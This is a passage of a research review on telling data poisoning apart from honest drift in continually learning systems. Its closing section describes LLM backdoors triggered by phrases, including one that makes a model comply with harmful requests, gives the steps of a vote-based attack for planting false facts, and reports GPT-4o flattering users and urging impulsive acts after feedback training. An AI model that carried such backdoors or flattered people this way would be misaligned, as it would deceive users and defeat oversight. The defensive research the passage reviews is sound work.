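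Both safeguards respond to how unusual the data are, so a new habit among honest users could trigger them too. They have to be relaxed if the new records keep arriving, or the model could never adapt.

### Results on 12 data streams

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on six artificial streams, with one to three million records each, and six real ones, with 2.3 to 9.6 million. The real streams covered protein structure, two particle physics tasks, laboratory sensors, attacks on connected devices and network intrusions. The drift in the artificial streams was synthetic. All the attacks were too, because no real benchmark for adversarial drift existed:

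- **Corrupted records:** 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the records, chosen at random, received a random wrong label.
- **False concepts:** 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 artificial concepts of 250 records each, produced by a data generator.

The competitors were EDDM and four other standard detectors. All worked with the same kind of classifier, a decision tree that updates as records arrive.

To compare the detectors, the study defines a *relative loss of robustness* for each attack level *l*:

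RLRₗ = (*M*₀ − *M*ₗ) / *M*₀

*M*₀ is the classifier's accuracy on the clean stream and *M*ₗ its accuracy under attack. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the loss is (90 − 72)/90 = 0.2. The study then averages the losses over the five levels.

By this definition, a lower figure is better, but the published results rank the highest figures best. The printed formula for the average also divides by the number of levels twice, so with five levels it could never exceed 0.2, yet the published figures go up to 0.95. The published figures are most likely the share of accuracy that each classifier kept, and the table below presents them that way, though their ranking is more trustworthy than their exact values. The table gives averages over the 12 streams for the new detector and its weakest and strongest competitors.

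| Detector | Corrupted records | False concepts | Corrupted records, few labels | False concepts, few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | 57% | 39% | 47% | 26% |
| WSTD, the best competitor | 66% | 46% | 56% | 34% |
| Robust Boltzmann machine | 82% | 75% | 74% | 66% |

In the last two columns, only 5% to 30% of the records had labels, which is closer to conditions on a site where most people never vote. The new detector ranked first on every stream in all four conditions.

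False concepts did more damage than scattered errors, though they involved far fewer records. Even 100 false concepts contain only 25,000 records, at most 2.5% of any stream.

Limiting the influence of extreme records worked better against corrupted records, and the gates worked better against false concepts. Averaged over streams with full and sparse labels, the plain Boltzmann machine kept 58% of its accuracy under corrupted records and 35% under false concepts, not much better than the standard detectors. Limiting extreme records raised these figures to 71% and 48%, and the gates alone raised them to 65% and 60%. Using both raised them to 76% and 70%.

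These results show that the detector tolerates bad data, but they are weaker evidence that it can tell an attack from an honest change. The "corrupted records" are random label flips, the simplest kind of honest noise, so nothing in that half of the study is specific to an attacker. The false concepts imitate an attack better, but Korycki and Krawczyk measured the classifier's accuracy and didn't count how many real drifts the detector caught or how many false ones it accepted. They infer from the high accuracy that the detector still responds to real drift.

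The loss measure can't settle this, because it compares each system only with its own accuracy on clean data, *M*₀. A detector that never reacted could have a poor *M*₀ and still lose very little accuracy under attack. The tests also included no human users and no attacker who knew about the safeguards and tried to get around them.

### Alarms in device-network traffic

A newer study, *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026), compares the alarms directly with the poisoned records. It poisoned the training data of five online learners for traffic from internet-connected devices. All five use decision trees that update with each record, and three combine many trees. The study applied EDDM and two other detectors to the learners' output, and focused on EDDM because it gave the most alarms.

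The table shows what happened to the undefended learners when the researchers flipped none, 40% or all of the training labels.

| Learner | Accuracy at 0%, 40% and 100% flipped | EDDM alarms at 0%, 40% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 94.2%, 94.2%, 5.8% | 13, 13, 10 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 94.2%, 94.2%, 5.8% | 13, 13, 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 94.2%, 83.9%, 5.8% | 13, 3, 10 |
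| Streaming random patches | 93.6%, 28.6%, 5.5% | 2, 5, 7 |
| Leveraging bagging | 89.8%, 19.1%, 5.8% | 0, 15, 10 |

Nwokoye and colleagues warn that detected drift is not conclusive evidence of poisoning. Three of the learners raised 13 alarms on clean data, and the number of alarms did not rise steadily with the amount of poison. In the label-flip experiments, none of the alarms coincided with a flipped record.

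The warning is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. A model that gave every record the most common label would get an accuracy of 94.2% and exactly the precision and F1 score that the study reports with it. The two Hoeffding trees seem to have done this, which would explain why flipping 40% of the labels made no difference to them, because the most common label stayed the same. When all the labels were flipped, they apparently gave every record the rarer label. The alarm counts fit this explanation. Every learner with an accuracy of 94.2% raised 13 alarms and every learner with 5.8% raised 10, so the alarms probably depend on where records with the rarer label fall in the traffic, not on the poisoning.

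The lack of overlap is also hard to interpret. The study found none even when every training label was false, although any alarm during training would then have coincided with a flipped label. The alarms presumably came from separate test data. Exact overlap would be too strict a test anyway, because a detector needs several errors before it reacts. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) uses a rule that would be fairer for matching alarms with an attack, counting an alarm as correct if it comes within a fixed number of records after the drift begins.

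In a second attack, *noise injection*, Nwokoye and colleagues left the labels correct and changed each feature by up to 10% of its range. This did much less harm. Leveraging bagging fell to 60.7% accuracy when 40% of the records were noisy, but the other learners stayed above 89%, and the adaptive random forest improved from 94.2% to 98.1%. Leveraging bagging also raised 24 alarms at that level, one of which coincided with an altered record.

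The study's defence, adversarial training, trains the learner on both the original data and an attacked copy. With this defence, the streaming random patches algorithm reached 90.6% accuracy when all the labels were flipped, but only 11.2% on clean data and 15.3% when 40% were flipped. This is probably because the defence also flips labels. With two classes, flipping a false label makes it correct, so the defence helps when every label is already false. On clean data, it adds a false copy of every record. An operator who doesn't know whether an attack is under way could not safely use a defence like this.

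This evidence applies only indirectly to human users, because the data recorded device traffic rather than people's opinions, and the false labels were random and simulated. The study also reports no repeated runs, and chance seems to matter, since the streaming random patches method raised 2 alarms on clean data in one series of experiments and 13 in the other.

### The cost of a wrong call

If an operator rejects a real change, the model becomes stale and keeps making mistakes about what users now want. If the operator accepts a false change, the attacker gets to teach the model. Let *q* be the posterior probability that a change is an attack, *S* the cost of a stale model and *A* the cost of a poisoned one. Rejecting the change is better on average when *qA* is greater than (1 − *q*)*S*, that is, when

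*q* > *S* / (*S* + *A*)

If a poisoned filter would do four times as much harm as a stale one, the operator should reject any change that is more than 20% likely to be an attack. If a stale filter would do four times as much harm as a poisoned one, the threshold is 80%.

*SpamDam* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of both drift and poisoning on spam detection. It collected more than 76,000 spam text messages from 2018 to 2023 that people had reported on social media. A model trained on an older public dataset, released in 2012, caught 99% of the spam in that dataset but less than 80% of the newer spam. Age may not explain all of this decline, because the old dataset had only 747 spam messages, all in English. By comparison, poisoning less than 5% of the data to make a model worse in general lowered recall by at most 1.6 percentage points.

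These figures alone don't justify accepting nearly every change, because the staleness built up over at least six years and rejecting a single month's data would do far less harm. The damage from poisoning also depends on the attacker's goal. In another test, the attacker wanted the filter to block legitimate messages that matched a chosen pattern, such as those of a well-known organisation. Poisoning 1% of the spam messages made the attack succeed up to 54% of the time, while overall accuracy changed by only 1.58%. An operator who compared the old and new filters by accuracy could easily miss the attack. Li and colleagues measured the harm from staleness and the harm from poisoning separately, and did not test a way of telling an honest change from an attack.

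A natural compromise is to wait before accepting a new pattern as real drift. Khan and Sadaoui note that a new pattern has to remain stable for some time before a detector can distinguish it from noise. A longer wait keeps out short attacks, but it leaves the model stale for longer after every real change, and a patient attacker can outlast it. Operators also have to protect the detector, because attackers can poison one that is retrained on outside data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines this risk for malware.

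*Biometric Backdoors* (2019) comes closest to measuring both errors, mistaking real drift for an attack and mistaking an attack for real drift, on data from real people. It concerns face-recognition systems that add each accepted image to the user's stored profile to keep up as the person ages or grows a beard. An attacker can exploit this by submitting altered images that gradually move the profile towards their own face.

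An earlier defence rejected updates that moved the profile too far too quickly, but according to *Biometric Backdoors* nobody had measured how many honest updates it would reject. The paper's own detector looks at the direction of the updates. The system represents each image as a list of numbers, and the detector computes the difference **d** between the centre of the profile and each new image. It then compares consecutive differences:

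cos *θ* = (**d**₁ · **d**₂) / (|**d**₁| |**d**₂|)

A value near 1 means that two updates shift the profile in the same direction. Poisoned updates should do this consistently because they all move it towards the attacker's face, while honest updates should vary more in direction.

But honest changes can also have a consistent direction. The researchers compared simulated attacks with about 1.13 million legitimate updates, made from photographs grouped by age, pose, facial hair or glasses. They set the detector's threshold so that the share of attacks it missed equalled the share of honest updates it rejected. Across three recognition models, this error rate was between 5.4% and 7.9% overall, but between 11% and 15% for people wearing glasses or sunglasses, because glasses shift the images in a very consistent way. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned image,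 when the system still accepted the attacker's own face less than 6% of the time.

The honest sequences were photographs in random order within each group, so they don't show how a person's appearance changes from one login to the next. The data also consist of faces, not labels that users supplied. Still, the figures show that when attacks are rare, a detector can reject far more honest updates than poisoned ones. At an error rate of 7.7%, with one poisoned update for every 1,000 honest ones, the detector would reject about 83 honest updates for each poisoned one it caught.

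## Using the date of a record to limit what an attacker can do

An operator who waits before accepting a new pattern keeps out short attacks without judging whether anyone meant harm. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, turned this idea into a guarantee. They assume that attackers can add any number of records but cannot backdate them, so no poisoned record is dated before the attack began.

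Most earlier guarantees hold only while the number of poisoned records stays below a limit, which can be as low as 0.1% of the data. On a site with open registration, one person can exceed that limit by opening more accounts, but the extra accounts don't let them change last year's data.

### Earliness and duration

Wang and Feizi describe an attack by two lengths of time:

earliness = *t*_end − *t*_first + 1

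duration = *t*_last − *t*_first + 1

Here *t*_first and *t*_last are the dates of the first and last poisoned records, and *t*_end is the last period of data collection before training. Suppose a mail service retrains its filter at the end of December, and a spammer cast false votes from March to May. The attack has an earliness of 10 months and a duration of 3 months. If the spammer had cast only two false votes, one in March and one in December, the duration would be 10 months.

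Attackers may also remove honest records, or block them and submit them again later. The definitions count these as poisoned too.

### A vote among models from different years

The defence, *temporal aggregation*, works like this:

1. Divide the data into periods by date.
2. At the end of each period, train one new model on the last *n* periods, and keep the older models.
3. To classify an item, ask the latest *k* models and take the most common answer.

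*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) notes that other defences with guarantees also split the data and train several models. Splitting by date has the advantage that the operator trains only one new model per period, which most operators would do anyway.

Suppose the mail service has seven models, each trained on one year of data from 2020 to 2026. An advertisement for cheap pills arrives, and all seven classify it as spam. A spammer who started in 2024 could have corrupted at most three of the models, however many false votes they cast, so the other four would still form a majority. A spammer who started in 2023 could have corrupted four, which is enough to change the result.

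The guarantee is weaker when the models disagree. The table shows the worst result each attacker could force, with votes for "spam" first.

| Answers before the attack | Attack since 2025 | Since 2024 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven "spam" | 5–2 | 4–3 | 3–4 |
| Only the 2021 model "not spam" | 4–3 | 3–4 | 2–5 |

In general, an attack with an earliness of *τ* periods can affect only the latest *τ* models. Let *A* be the number of older models that give the winning answer and *B* the number that give some other answer. The result is safe if *A* > *B* + *τ* for every other answer. (Equality is enough if the rule for breaking ties favours the winner.)

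If only the attack's duration is limited, it could have happened at any time, so the operator has to check every run of consecutive models. When each model trains on *n* periods of data, an attack that lasts *τ* periods can affect up to *τ* + *n* − 1 models. For yearly models, a two-year attack can affect two models if *n* = 1. It can affect three if *n* = 2, because the training data for the model built the year after the attack still includes a poisoned year.

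The operator can run these checks on each message using only the votes, without knowing whether an attack took place. A safe result means that no attack within the limit could have changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong if most of the models made the same mistake for reasons unrelated to an attack.

### Monthly models for news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The task was to predict which of 41 categories each headline appeared in. They simulated an operator who retrains every month, so each month's models were trained only on earlier headlines. They used the first 36 months only for training and tested on 91,329 headlines from the remaining 35 months.

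Without poisoning any data, the researchers used the models' votes to calculate how early an attack would have had to start, or how long it would have had to last, to change each correct answer.

A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.1% of the time, and a vote among 24 monthly models was almost as accurate. For a sizeable share of headlines, the vote also guaranteed the correct answer against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months before training, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The limit on how long an attack can last is shorter because the guarantee has to cover attacks at any point in the two years, including the most recent months. No vote among 24 such models could give a guarantee beyond 12 months, because by then the attacker could control half of them.

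Using more models in the vote made the guarantees much longer but slightly reduced accuracy. Training each model on more months of data made the duration guarantee much shorter.

### What reliance on older data costs

The headlines drifted without any attacker. The table shows the accuracy of a single model trained on the latest one, six or twelve months.

| Category | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
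|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.1% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| World news | 59.0% | 36.8% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 55.4% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 51.7% | 57.3% |

Overall accuracy hardly changes, but accuracy on world news falls by more than half. HuffPost used most of its categories in only some months, so part of this drift probably came from editors reorganising the site. Travel and college headlines seem to have changed less, and the models did better on them when given more examples.

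These figures are for single models, and the study doesn't break down the vote by category. But a vote that includes two-year-old models also relies on old data, so it could well do badly on world news too.

Voting among the yearly mail models delays an honest change. Suppose users stop wanting a certain newsletter at the start of 2024. The models for 2020 to 2023 classify it as "not spam" and those for 2024 to 2026 as "spam", so the vote is 4 to 3 for "not spam". The filter starts classifying the newsletter as spam only when the 2027 model replaces the 2020 one. With 24 monthly models, the vote would take about a year to reflect a change this clear.

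Because the vote treats honest users and attackers alike, it delays honest users for as long as it protects against attackers. If an operator shortens the delay for the ticket buyers, the spammers' delay gets shorter too.

A successful attack also takes a long time to wear off. If a spammer corrupts the models for 2023 to 2026 and then leaves, those four models keep their majority until the 2030 model replaces the 2023 one, unless the operator finds and removes them first. A single model that keeps training can recover sooner. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) studied a model that many participants train together over 200 rounds. When the attackers took part only in the first 120 rounds, later clean training repaired the damage. Attacks in later rounds did more harm to the final model.

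### When the date is wrong

A site that dates each vote when it arrives can usually rely on those dates. If users can edit old votes or reviews, the site needs to give each edited record a new date. Otherwise, someone who takes over an old account can change its records while keeping their dates from before the attack.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on datasets that list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. Anyone who buys an expired web domain can replace the images at its addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, both large datasets. A defence that relied on the date of the list would treat the new images as old ones.

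Operators can stop an attacker from replacing files later by storing a digital fingerprint of each file and rejecting any that have changed. But a changed file is very weak evidence of poisoning, because most changes are harmless. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals. Researchers checked a few thousand of the domains involved and found no sign of an attack.

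Even when the dates are right, a brief attack can get into the data. Many models train on copies of Wikipedia that the Wikimedia Foundation makes on a published schedule. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get vandalism into the training data even if patrollers revert it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that attackers could have poisoned 6.5% of documents this way. They suggest copying articles in random order, or waiting before including an edit so that patrollers have time to revert it. Temporal aggregation would cope well with a single attack, which would affect only one period, but an attack repeated every month for a year would have a duration of 12 months.

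### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

Attackers usually can't change a saved copy of an old model either. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses such copies to look for suspicious records in a data stream. In the attack it studies, the attacker makes small changes to images, tailored to the model's current state. The early batches do limited harm but leave the model fragile, and a final batch then makes its accuracy collapse.

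Their measure, *memorization discrepancy*, is the difference between the outputs of an older and the current version of the model on the same record:

*D*( *f*(*x*; *θ*_old), *f*(*x*; *θ*_now) )

Here *f* gives the probability of each label for the record *x*, and *θ* stands for the model's parameters. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all labels, where *p* is the older probability and *q* the current one. Suppose the older version gave a photograph a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog. The score is about 0.01 if the current version gives 85% and 15%, and about 1.15 if it gives 20% and 80%.

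Poisoned images should score higher than clean ones because the attacker designed them for the current model, not the older one. With one type of network, clean images averaged 0.73 and poisoned ones 4.02 when the older version was 28 passes through the training data behind the current one. With another type, poisoned images scored lower than clean ones at most of the shorter intervals, so the result depends on which older version is used.

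The defence alters suspicious images instead of deleting them. It changes each one in small steps that make its label easier for the model to predict, and stops when the score falls below a threshold or after a fixed number of steps. The table gives the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which started at 86.3%. Gradient clipping, one of the alternatives, limits how much each batch can change the model.

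| Defence | After 100 clean batches | After the early poisoned batches | After the final batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Correct every image | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Correct images with high scores | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The score helps mainly by reducing how often clean images are corrected. Its advantage under attack is small. On two other datasets, its final accuracy was 0.1 and 1.0 points above the next best defence.

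Attackers who know about the score can try to keep it low, but doing so weakens the attack. In one test without a defence, the final batch lowered accuracy by 30 points when the attacker ignored the score and by 5 points when the attacker kept it low.

Honest data of a new kind can also raise the score. Scores rose when Zhu and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a model trained on CIFAR-10, though the age of the comparison model affected these scores less than those of poisoned images. Even with familiar data and no poisoned images, the condition for correcting an image was met 28% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24% on CIFAR-100. A higher threshold would flag fewer of these images, but in another test a high threshold let 87.5% of attacks through, compared with 12.5% for a low one.

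User feedback raises a further problem because the score does not depend on the recorded label. A false "not spam" vote on an ordinary email gets the same score as a correct vote on it. Once the filter starts to learn from a new voting pattern, its old and current versions will disagree about the affected messages, and those messages' scores will rise. This would happen with both the ticket buyers' booking confirmations and a spammer's campaign.

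### A guarantee against an attacker who adapts

Limits on duration don't help if the attack never stops. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who sees the model after every update and uses it to choose the next poisoned record. Its guarantee assumes a limit on the share of poisoned records, not on their dates. Each record has the same fixed probability *ε* of being poisoned, and all other records come from a benign distribution that never changes. The attacker can submit any record within set limits, such as a maximum size.

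The guarantee covers the long-run average of a loss ℓ that the attacker wants to increase, such as the model's prediction error. For any bounded function *λ* of the model's parameters *θ*,

average loss ≤ the maximum of ℓ(*θ*) + E[*λ*(*θ*′)] − *λ*(*θ*)

The maximum is over all possible parameters and all records the attacker could submit. *θ*′ stands for the parameters after the next update, and E is the average over the benign and poisoned records that might come next. The bound holds because *λ* can't rise forever. Over a long run its increases and decreases average out to zero, which leaves only the loss. A poor choice of *λ* still gives a valid bound, but a loose one, so the researchers search for the quadratic function that gives the lowest bound.

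Suppose a site estimates an average rating, and each new rating moves the estimate 1% of the way towards that rating. All honest users give four stars, and 5% of ratings come from an attacker. The attacker does the most damage by always giving one star, even if they can watch the estimate. The estimate then settles around 3.85, with an average squared error of about 0.025.

Bose and colleagues tested their method on linear classifiers that told two kinds of image apart, such as handwritten ones and sevens. They used other pairs of digits to choose how fast the classifier learned and how strongly to penalise large parameters. They poisoned 1% to 5% of the records using three attacks, one of which only flipped labels. The loss always stayed below the bound. The worst possible loss lies between the loss from the strongest attack they tried and the bound.

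They also trained a model on HelpSteer, a public dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, to predict how helpful or correct an answer is. Badly chosen settings had high bounds and were vulnerable to the attacks, while the settings chosen with the method had lower bounds. All the models were linear, with about 30 features per record, and the researchers leave deep networks to future work.

### If the benign distribution moves

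The bound no longer applies if honest behaviour changes. Suppose there is no attacker, but the honest users in the rating example start giving three stars instead of four. The squared error jumps to about 1, or 40 times the bound, and takes about 180 ratings to fall back below the bound. An operator might wrongly conclude that attackers now supplied more than 5% of the ratings. Averaging over a long run would eventually remove the effect of a single change, but not of repeated changes.

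To calculate a new bound, the operator needs clean examples of the new behaviour, which are hard to get while an attack is suspected. Bose and colleagues choose settings that work well across many distributions, which may make the model more robust, but their calculation still assumes that each distribution stays fixed.

The share of poisoned records can also change over time. If attackers supply 5% of a year's ratings but submit them all in one month, while honest ratings arrive evenly, they supply about 39% of that month's ratings. The bound for 5% doesn't cover this, but temporal aggregation is designed for large, short attacks.

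Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied one such defence, a penalty on how far each batch of data moves the parameters when a model learns from successive batches. They proved that if an attacker can poison a constant share of the batches and shift their data in a consistent direction, then for some problems no choice of penalty guarantees that the model converges to the right answer. The attacker's shifts look statistically the same as legitimate ones, so a penalty strong enough to block them also blocks what the model needs to learn.

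A guarantee is possible if the number of poisoned batches stays fixed as the stream grows. Hu and Duan's defence compares the model's last two updates and discards both when the difference is unusually large. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into 100 batches, 10 of them poisoned, it detected every attack.

The proof assumes that the true relation between inputs and labels is the same in every batch. When that relation changes, the detection score adds the difference between honest batches to the attacker's alterations. A large enough honest change would therefore also trigger the defence, and the operator would lose the first batch that showed the change.

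## Language models that keep learning from user corrections

A large language model first learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web (*pretraining*). It then learns from smaller sets of examples and human preferences, which turn it into an assistant (*post-training*). After release, its developer can keep training it on users' votes and corrections. Poisoned data can enter at any of these stages, and it can be far rarer than honest errors.

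### How few documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how rare poisoned data can be and still affect a model. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and included a fixed number of poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

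The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the ordinary documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million of them. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean documents, the rate Ramachandran and colleagues reported for mail accounts, would flag about 440,000 of them. If 1% of the ordinary documents contained an honest mistake, those documents would outnumber the poisoned ones by more than 10,000 to 1.

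During post-training, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Backdoors that trigger more complex behaviour than gibberish may need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, and they didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a pretraining backdoor survived clean post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model above, that share would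 be about 155,000 documents instead of 250. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), by contrast, clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted at an earlier stage of post-training.

A chatbot can also pick up false text from the web without being trained on it. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) points out that false documents mislead a model that looks things up while answering, just as false training data mislead a model that learns from them. A false page can influence a live search only while the search can find it, whereas its effect through training starts when the developer trains on it and can outlast the page. So if a chatbot repeats false text that someone posted for AI systems to collect, that alone doesn't show that the text has poisoned the model's training.

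### False facts from ordinary votes

An attacker doesn't need access to the training data if the developer trains on votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, describe an attack that any user could try:

1. Ask the model to flip a coin and give one of two answers, for instance that an imaginary animal called a wag exists or that it doesn't.
2. Give a thumbs-up when the false answer comes up, and a thumbs-down when the true one does.
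3. Repeat this with different wording, and wait for the developer to train on the votes.

The coin flip matters because the attacker can vote only on answers that the model writes. If the model never gave the false answer, the attacker would have nothing to reward, and if it always did, the reward would change little. Hillel and colleagues report that a few hundred such interactions can plant false facts, fake financial news or insecure coding patterns, which then appear in answers to ordinary questions.

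In another test, an attacker could write the training examples directly. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were poisoned, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the attack.

One user could hardly supply 10% of the votes on a large service. That would matter less if an attack's success depends more on the number of false votes than on their share. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more, but they studied backdoors rather than facts learned from votes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also cites a 2025 proof that misleading a model trained on a fixed set of preferences may take a large number of false ones.

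A thumbs-up for a false answer might come from an attacker or from someone doing it for fun. Sincere praise can also do harm. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user got a chatbot to break its safety rules and then responded positively. The user was probably just pleased to get what they asked for, but a model trained on that praise would learn to break the rules more often.

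### Flattery without an attacker

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began a full rollback three days later. No attacker was involved. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said the votes probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and it also named changes to memory and fresher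 data as possible causes.

None of the filters for unreliable users would have helped much. People who liked being flattered voted honestly and agreed with one another, so a method that estimates reliability from agreement would have rated them as reliable. OpenAI's trial of the update with a small number of users also looked good, but such trials measure success partly by the same votes. The warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It has since added tests for flattery to its release process. These work somewhat like a trusted set, since they don't depend on what users reward.

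*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of a commercial chatbot, explains how honest votes can become biased. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot tends to thank them or wish them good night, but seldom gave one to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer later. A model trained to predict votes therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions, and the end-of-conversation votes encouraged flattery. Because of these biases and a failed experiment, the team decided against training the chatbot directly on predicted votes and used them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

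Users' feedback can also change over time. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone may enjoy praise in the first week and tire of it by the fourth. Their later votes would then contradict their earlier ones, although both were sincere.

### Sorting corrections by consistency

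A vote only shows whether a user liked an answer, while a correction also gives the answer the user thinks is right. In *Reinforced Interactive Continual Learning via Real-time Noisy Human Feedback*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduce RiCL, a method that trains a language model on corrections as they arrive. The model labels the relation between two things in a sentence, such as a person and the city where they were born.

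RiCL uses a second model, the *purifier*, to decide which corrections to believe. The purifier learns from each new batch of corrections, using a training loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels than the usual one. It judges each correction by its margin, the measure from the label audits, which is negative when the purifier scores another label higher than the user's. The sorting works like this:

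1. When a correction arrives, the purifier computes its margin. If the margin is zero or more, the correction counts as clean, and otherwise as noisy.
2. Once enough corrections have arrived, the latest version of the purifier computes the margin again.
3. If both results agree, RiCL stores the record as clean or noisy. If they disagree, it discards the record.
4. On clean records, the main model learns to prefer the user's label to plausible alternatives. On noisy ones, it learns from the text and ignores the label.

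Suppose a user changes "founder" to "employee", and the purifier scores "employee" at 1.2 and "founder" at 2.0. The margin is −0.8, so the correction counts as noisy. If a later purifier gives a margin of −0.3, RiCL stores the record but treats its label as unreliable. If the later margin is 0.4, RiCL discards the record.

If people honestly began using a label differently, RiCL would probably treat their earliest corrections as noisy, discard those that arrived while the purifier's classifications were changing, and treat later ones as clean. A persistent attacker's corrections could be treated the same way, because the purifier trains on them too. The gaslight trolls in SafetyMix got past Meta's filters in much the same way.

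The researchers simulated the human feedback by replacing some correct labels in two public datasets, Tacred and FewRel. With 20% of the labels wrong, RiCL ended with an average accuracy of 82.7% on Tacred and 84.8% on FewRel, compared with 74.3% and 81.9% for the best competing method. With 40% wrong, it reached about 79% on Tacred and 83.8% on FewRel, and with half the Tacred labels wrong, it reached 74.0%.

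The purifier accounts for only part of the method's performance. When Yang and colleagues removed it at 20% noise, accuracy fell by just 1.5 points on Tacred and 1.7 on FewRel, though the model also forgot more of what it had learned from earlier tasks. They don't report the purifier's precision or recall, so it's unclear how many wrong corrections it caught or how many good ones it rejected.

The noise was also *symmetric*, meaning every wrong label was equally likely. Each Tacred task had four main relations. With half the labels wrong, each wrong relation got about 17% of all labels, so the correct one was still three times as common as any other. An attacker who always chose the same wrong relation would have made it as common as the correct one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the purifier is tuned for symmetric noise and may not handle biased, context-dependent or adversarial feedback.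 Their tests introduced new relations over time, but the correct label for a given sentence never changed.

### Ten identical corrections

Unlike RiCL, which changes the model for everyone, *Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and keeps a small numerical record for each user. The model chooses from a fixed list, such as 15 tags for a film. The user accepts the choice or names a better one, and this feedback affects only that user's later results.

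One part of the record counts how often the user has favoured each option. It gives option *a* a prior,

*q*(*a*) = *λ* ln( (*n*ₐ + *α*) / (*N* + *αK*) )

which the system adds to the language model's own score. Here *n*ₐ is the number of times the user has favoured the option, *N* is the total for all options, and *K* is the number of options on the list. The smoothing constant *α* keeps untried options from getting a share of zero, and *λ* sets the weight of the prior.

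Suppose there are five options, the smoothing constant *α* is 1, and a user makes the same correction ten times. The smoothed share of the chosen option is (10 + 1)/(10 + 5), or 11/15, and each of the others has 1/15, a ratio of 11 to 1. The paper's weight of 2 squares this ratio to 121 to 1. With the paper's *α* of 0.5, the ratio would be 21 to 1 before weighting and 441 to 1 afterwards.

The formula gives the same result for ten corrections from a lover of documentaries, ten from someone who has misunderstood what a tag means, and ten from a person who has broken into the account. The counts also never fade. After a break-in, the owner would have to choose another option ten times just to bring the two level, and so would an honest user whose taste had changed. (A second part of the record responds to individual corrections without using the counts, which would soften this effect.)

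False corrections stay in the account of the user who made them, because each user has a separate record. If an operator pooled the counts to help new users, one person's repeated false corrections would affect everybody.

In a test with 92 users and film tags, the system was right 44.8% of the time, compared with 39.4% for the language model alone. After two or more rounds of feedback, the figures were 56.1% and 41.6%. Feng and colleagues also tried simpler priors that used only the counts. Discounting old choices barely changed accuracy, which was 43.9% with the discount and 43.7% without it.

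They tested changing preferences and random errors on synthetic data, with eight simulated users in each condition:

| Condition | Language model alone | With user record |
|---|---|---|
| Stable preferences | 25.6% | 24.0% |
| Preferences partly change | 24.0% | 23.0% |
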